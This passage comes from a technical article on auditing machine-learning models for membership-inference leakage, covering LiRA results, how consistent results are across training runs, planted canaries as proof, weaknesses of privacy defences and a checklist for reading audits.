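| CIFAR-100 | Stronger measures, pretrained | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
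| Traffic signs | Standard | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | Stronger measures, pretrained | 98.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| Shopping records | Standard | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| Shopping records | Stronger measures | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% |

The stronger measures cut LiRA's true-positive rate by about three-quarters or more wherever it had been substantial, and changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. Developers get most of this protection from techniques worth using anyway.

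The drop on CIFAR-10 is a little smaller for an attacker who chooses the better version of LiRA. With pooled variances, the TPR fell from 3.5% under the stronger measures to 0.8% with pretraining added. The pretrained models also used a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The audit covered only the data used for adaptation, so it can't show whether the finished model leaks the images used to pretrain it.

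The next table shows what happened to the PPV on CIFAR-10 with the median threshold.

| Training | LiRA's variances | Intended FPR | Average FPR | PPV, 10% members | PPV, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Separate | 0.1% | 0.101% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| Stronger measures | Separate | 0.1% | 0.189% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| Stronger measures | Pooled | 0.1% | 0.103% | 79.2% | 26.6% |
| Stronger measures, pretrained | Pooled | 0.1% | 0.101% | 48.2% | 7.9% |
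| Standard | Separate | 0.001% | 0.002% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Stronger measures | Separate | 0.001% | 0.033% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Stronger measures | Pooled | 0.001% | 0.002% | 96.7% | 80.1% |
| Stronger measures, pretrained | Pooled | 0.001% | 0.002% | 83.5% | 59.3% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, the PPV is low mainly because LiRA finds fewer members. The threshold explains little of the fall in PPV. With the stronger measures, separate variances and an FPR of exactly 0.1%, a TPR of 2.7% gives a PPV of 75% when a tenth of candidates are members, while the median threshold gave 72.8%. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues instead attribute the fall mainly to the combination of rare members and borrowed thresholds that miss the intended FPR.

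At an intended FPR of 0.001%, the comparison with the usual method exaggerates the loss. The usual method chooses the threshold from the target's own scores, after seeing the same non-members that the evaluator uses to test it. As a result, it produces no false positives at that FPR, and its PPV is 100% in every experiment, whatever the share of members.

The averages at this FPR also combine very different outcomes. On the pretrained models, LiRA with pooled variances flagged about 21 members per target. If members are 1% of candidates, a target with no false positives has a PPV of 100%, and one with a single false positive has a PPV of about 18%. The average PPV was 59.3%, which is far from both. In the row with separate variances and the stronger measures, the average PPV is 66.5% when every target counts equally. A PPV calculated from the average TPR and FPR over all targets would be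 about 6%, because one or a few targets probably produced most of the false positives.

### Would another run flag the same records?

*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* uses the term "coverage" for the members that at least one run of an attack identifies, and "stability" for those that every run identifies. Dividing the size of the second group by the size of the first gives a simple measure of agreement between runs.

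Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 experiment with the stronger measures 12 times, training 256 models each time. They changed only the random choices, such as which images each model received and the order of the training batches. For each run, they listed every image that LiRA had correctly flagged on at least one of its 128 IN models, at an intended FPR of 0.001%. Of the 4,833 different images listed, only 367 (7.6%) were on all 12 lists. For any two runs, about half of the images on either list were on both. When the researchers added four runs with different training settings, only 2.5% of the listed images were on all 16 lists.

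Part of this disagreement comes from requiring all 12 runs to agree. Suppose LiRA flags an image on 1% of the models trained on it. The chance that it flags the image at least once in 128 tries is 72%, but the chance that this happens in all 12 runs is only 2%. The image would appear on some lists and not others even though its exposure never changed.

Stricter lists were no more consistent across runs. The researchers also looked for images that LiRA flagged on at least 64 of the 128 IN models and on none of the OUT models. No image met this condition in all 12 runs. The condition is hard to meet, since one false positive in any run disqualifies an image, but the result shows that a list from one run is weak evidence.

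Rankings were steadier from run to run. Each image was ranked by its median log-ratio over the IN models minus its median over the OUT models. The average rank correlation between two runs was 83.5%. Two runs had 330 of their top 500 images in common on average, and all 12 runs had 134 in common. About 90% of the images that dropped out of the top 1% in some run stayed in the top 6%.

A developer who wants to protect the most exposed records should therefore include a generous share from the top of the ranking. Across all 12 runs, the top 2.24% of each ranking had 368 images in common, almost the same number as the lists made with a threshold. Those top shares contained only 2,280 different images in total, compared with 4,833 for the threshold lists. The ranking shows which records a training recipe tends to expose, but not whether a particular model was trained on a given record.

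Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues add that disagreement between runs does not make a released model safe. An attacker needs to succeed only against that model, and a record that escapes detection in one training run may be exposed in the next, as with the language models.

### Proving a claim about someone else's model

An outsider who wants to prove that a company trained a model on a particular record faces a harder problem. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, consider an author who must convince a judge that the test would rarely flag the author's text if the company had left it out. Measuring that rate requires training the same model many times without the text. This is impossible when the company keeps its data and methods secret, and too expensive for the largest models even when it doesn't.

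A false-positive rate (FPR) measured on other non-members can be wrong for the record being tested. Suppose that, of all possible models trained without a certain article, half have a loss of 0 on it and half have a loss of 1, while the loss on every other non-member is always 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would wrongly identify the article as a member for half of these models, yet its measured FPR on the other non-members would be zero. This is an extreme case of records having different error rates under one threshold.

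Finding suitable non-members is also difficult. Texts written after the training cut-off have the same dating problem as those in the language-model studies. An author could instead use unpublished drafts of the same article, but other people may have quoted or discussed the published version. The model could then predict that version better than the drafts without having trained on the article itself.

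Zhang and colleagues propose planting random information before publication. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article. To test a model later, it would rank the real number against all the other possible numbers by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the article and the number was random, then

FPR ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possibilities and k is the worst rank that still counts as a positive. With a billion possible numbers, requiring the real one to be among the 1,000 with the lowest loss limits the FPR to one in a million. This needs no reference models and no assumption about the shape of any distribution, but the site has to plan ahead. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks that the owner adds at random before publication, and the extraction of long passages that a model would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

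Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. A company accused of training on a certain photograph could discredit the test by showing that it also flags similar photographs the company never had. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can identify a memorised group of similar records but can't reliably show which of them the model trained on. A positive result therefore can't support a claim about one exact file. This matters less to a patient who wants to know whether a model trained on any of their scans, if all the similar scans are theirs.

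### What an auditor needs to know

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes such claims from an audit by a model's owner before release. The owner already knows who the members are and wants to find out how much a capable attacker could learn. Setting the threshold from the target's own scores is reasonable in this audit, because it shows the best result the score could give at each FPR. The auditor can avoid misleadingly perfect results at very low FPRs by choosing the threshold on half of the non-members and measuring the FPR on the other half. If the auditor is checking a differential privacy claim, the rarity of members doesn't matter, because the claim limits the TPR and FPR whatever the share of members.

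An auditor also needs to know about the worst cases, such as those in the reproducibility experiment. In each run, LiRA flagged about 120 images on at least half of their IN models and on none of their OUT models. The average TPR at the same intended FPR was only about 0.25%, so a developer who saw only the average would not suspect that training exposed any image this much. These are not certain identifications, because an image with no false positives in 128 trials could still have an FPR of 2%.

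Aerni and colleagues found that the same mistake had made several privacy defences look much better than they were. They re-tested five on CIFAR-10, tuning each to protect privacy as well as possible with at least 88% accuracy. They trained 64 models per defence and measured the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, both on 500 ordinary images and on images chosen to resemble the records that the defence protects worst. The TPR was 2 to more than 50 times higher on the chosen images.

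The ranking of the defences changed too. Data-free knowledge distillation did best of the five on ordinary images but second worst on mislabelled images, where the TPR was 72.2%. This defence trains a model on private images, then uses it to train a second model on synthetic images. The private images leaked even though only the second model is released.

The right test images depend on the defence. The SELENA defence trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate, for each record, only the models that didn't train on that record. Testing it with mislabelled images alone gave a TPR of 13.8%. But if a mislabelled image has a near-duplicate in the training data, some of the models that label the duplicate for the final model have trained on the mislabelled image, and they pass on its wrong label. The TPR rose to 52.7% when duplicates were present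 half of the time, and the attack was almost perfect when they were always present.

Wrong labels made little difference in self-supervised learning, where the network learns most of its features without labels. Images from outside CIFAR-10 were more vulnerable, with a TPR of up to 65% when the attacker could inspect the part of the network that learned the features.

The attack also has to suit the defence. If a defence hides the model's confidence, a low TPR from LiRA may only mean that LiRA was the wrong test. HAMP, for example, returns altered probabilities that keep only the order of the labels, and standard LiRA had a TPR of 2.1% against it. Aerni and colleagues ignored the probabilities and checked whether the model correctly classified 18 altered copies of each image, which raised the TPR almost threefold.

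They also compared the defences with DP-SGD, using so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless (ε above 100 million). DP-SGD reached 91% accuracy, and the other defences with similar accuracy had TPRs at least 5.5 times higher on the most vulnerable images. DP-SGD lost this advantage when they raised its accuracy to about 92%. Some exposure may be unavoidable at very high accuracy on this dataset, because a model may have to memorise rare images to classify similar ones. These results all come from CIFAR-10, so the defences could rank differently on other data.

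### Which records and models are most exposed

The most exposed records are usually those whose output the model could not have predicted from the rest of its training data. Besides the mislabelled and unusual pictures described earlier, Aerni and colleagues found ambiguous pictures among them, such as one of a bird on a car. Whether a record is unusual depends on the other records. If a developer adds many pictures of boats on land, the model learns to recognise such pictures, and the membership of each one becomes harder to detect. Removing the most exposed records can make the remaining ones easier to detect.

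The gap between a model's training and test accuracy is a poor guide to its overall vulnerability to membership inference. In the original LiRA experiments, the attack's TPR differed a hundredfold between some CIFAR-10 models with the same gap. Accuracy counts a correct label the same whether the model gives it a probability of 0.6 or 0.9999, but a membership test uses that difference.

The loss ratio reflects this difference in confidence. Across 41 combinations of dataset, architecture and training recipe, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 between the loss ratio and LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. Models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable. The developer can compute the ratio in minutes, without reference models.

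The loss ratio works best for comparing versions of one model. The standard shopping model had a lower loss ratio than the CIFAR-10 model with stronger measures (1.7 against 1.9) but a higher TPR (4.5% against 2.7%). The ratio is unstable when the training loss is close to zero. Halving that loss from 0.0032 to 0.0016 doubles the ratio, although the corresponding probability only rises from 99.7% to 99.8%. A model that has learned very little can also have a low ratio, so the researchers advise considering the test loss and accuracy too. Like other model-level measures, the ratio can't be used to detect a few exposed records.

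The amount of data matters as well. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* derives a power law for S, the number of training examples per class. It starts from a very simple classifier that stores the average of each class's examples and compares new records with it. Adding one record moves the average by an amount proportional to 1/S. The random choice of the other examples moves it by an amount proportional to 1/√S. The effect of membership, measured against the random variation, is therefore proportional to (1/S)/(1/√S) = 1/√S, and for large S

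TPR − FPR ≈ c / √S

where c depends on the record and the chosen FPR. Four times as many examples per class halve the attacker's advantage.

Pretrained image networks with only the last layer trained on the private data followed this law closely. The advantage for the most exposed record fell more slowly, roughly as S to the power −0.27, so halving it takes about 13 times as much data.

The same paper estimates how much data would bring the measured TPR down to the limit that differential privacy sets. For two classes, an FPR of 10% and ε = 1, reaching that limit takes about 160 examples per class for the average record and about 7 million for the most exposed record. For ε = 0.25, the numbers rise to 5,400 and 5.5 billion. These extrapolations guarantee nothing, but they show that collecting more data is not a practical way to protect the most exposed people. Networks trained from scratch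 were more vulnerable than the law predicted.

If the law also holds for each class separately, people in small classes are at greater risk. In a medical dataset with 5,000 images of a common disease and 50 of a rare one, the attacker's advantage would be about ten times larger for patients with the rare disease.

### A checklist for reading an audit

- **Purpose.** Does the audit measure how much a model could leak, or does it claim that a particular record was in the training data? A claim about one record needs much stronger evidence.
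- **Threshold.** Did the threshold come from the target's own labelled scores or from reference models? If it came from reference models, look for the FPR on known non-members of the target.
- **False positives.** How many non-members did the auditor test, and how many did the test flag? An FPR of 0.001% means little without these counts.
- **Comparable non-members.** Do members and non-members come from the same source and period? If a classifier that never sees the model can tell them apart, the membership result is unreliable.
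- **Share of members.** What PPV follows if members are 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the people an attacker might test?
- **Strength of the test.** Did the auditor try LiRA with both pooled and separate variances, and adapt the attack if the model hides or alters its probabilities?
- **The model tested.** Is it the version that the company will release, with the same augmentation and regularisation? If it started from a pretrained network, does the audit cover the pretraining data?
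- **The most exposed records.** Does the report give results for mislabelled, unusual or duplicated records, or only an average? Were the planted records suited to the defence in use?
- **Repetition.** How much do the results vary between target models, and did one bad target produce most of the false positives? A list of exposed records from a single run is likely to miss many others.
- **The conclusion.** A weak attack result supports "this test found little leakage", not "this model is private". A loss ratio near 1 doesn't change that.
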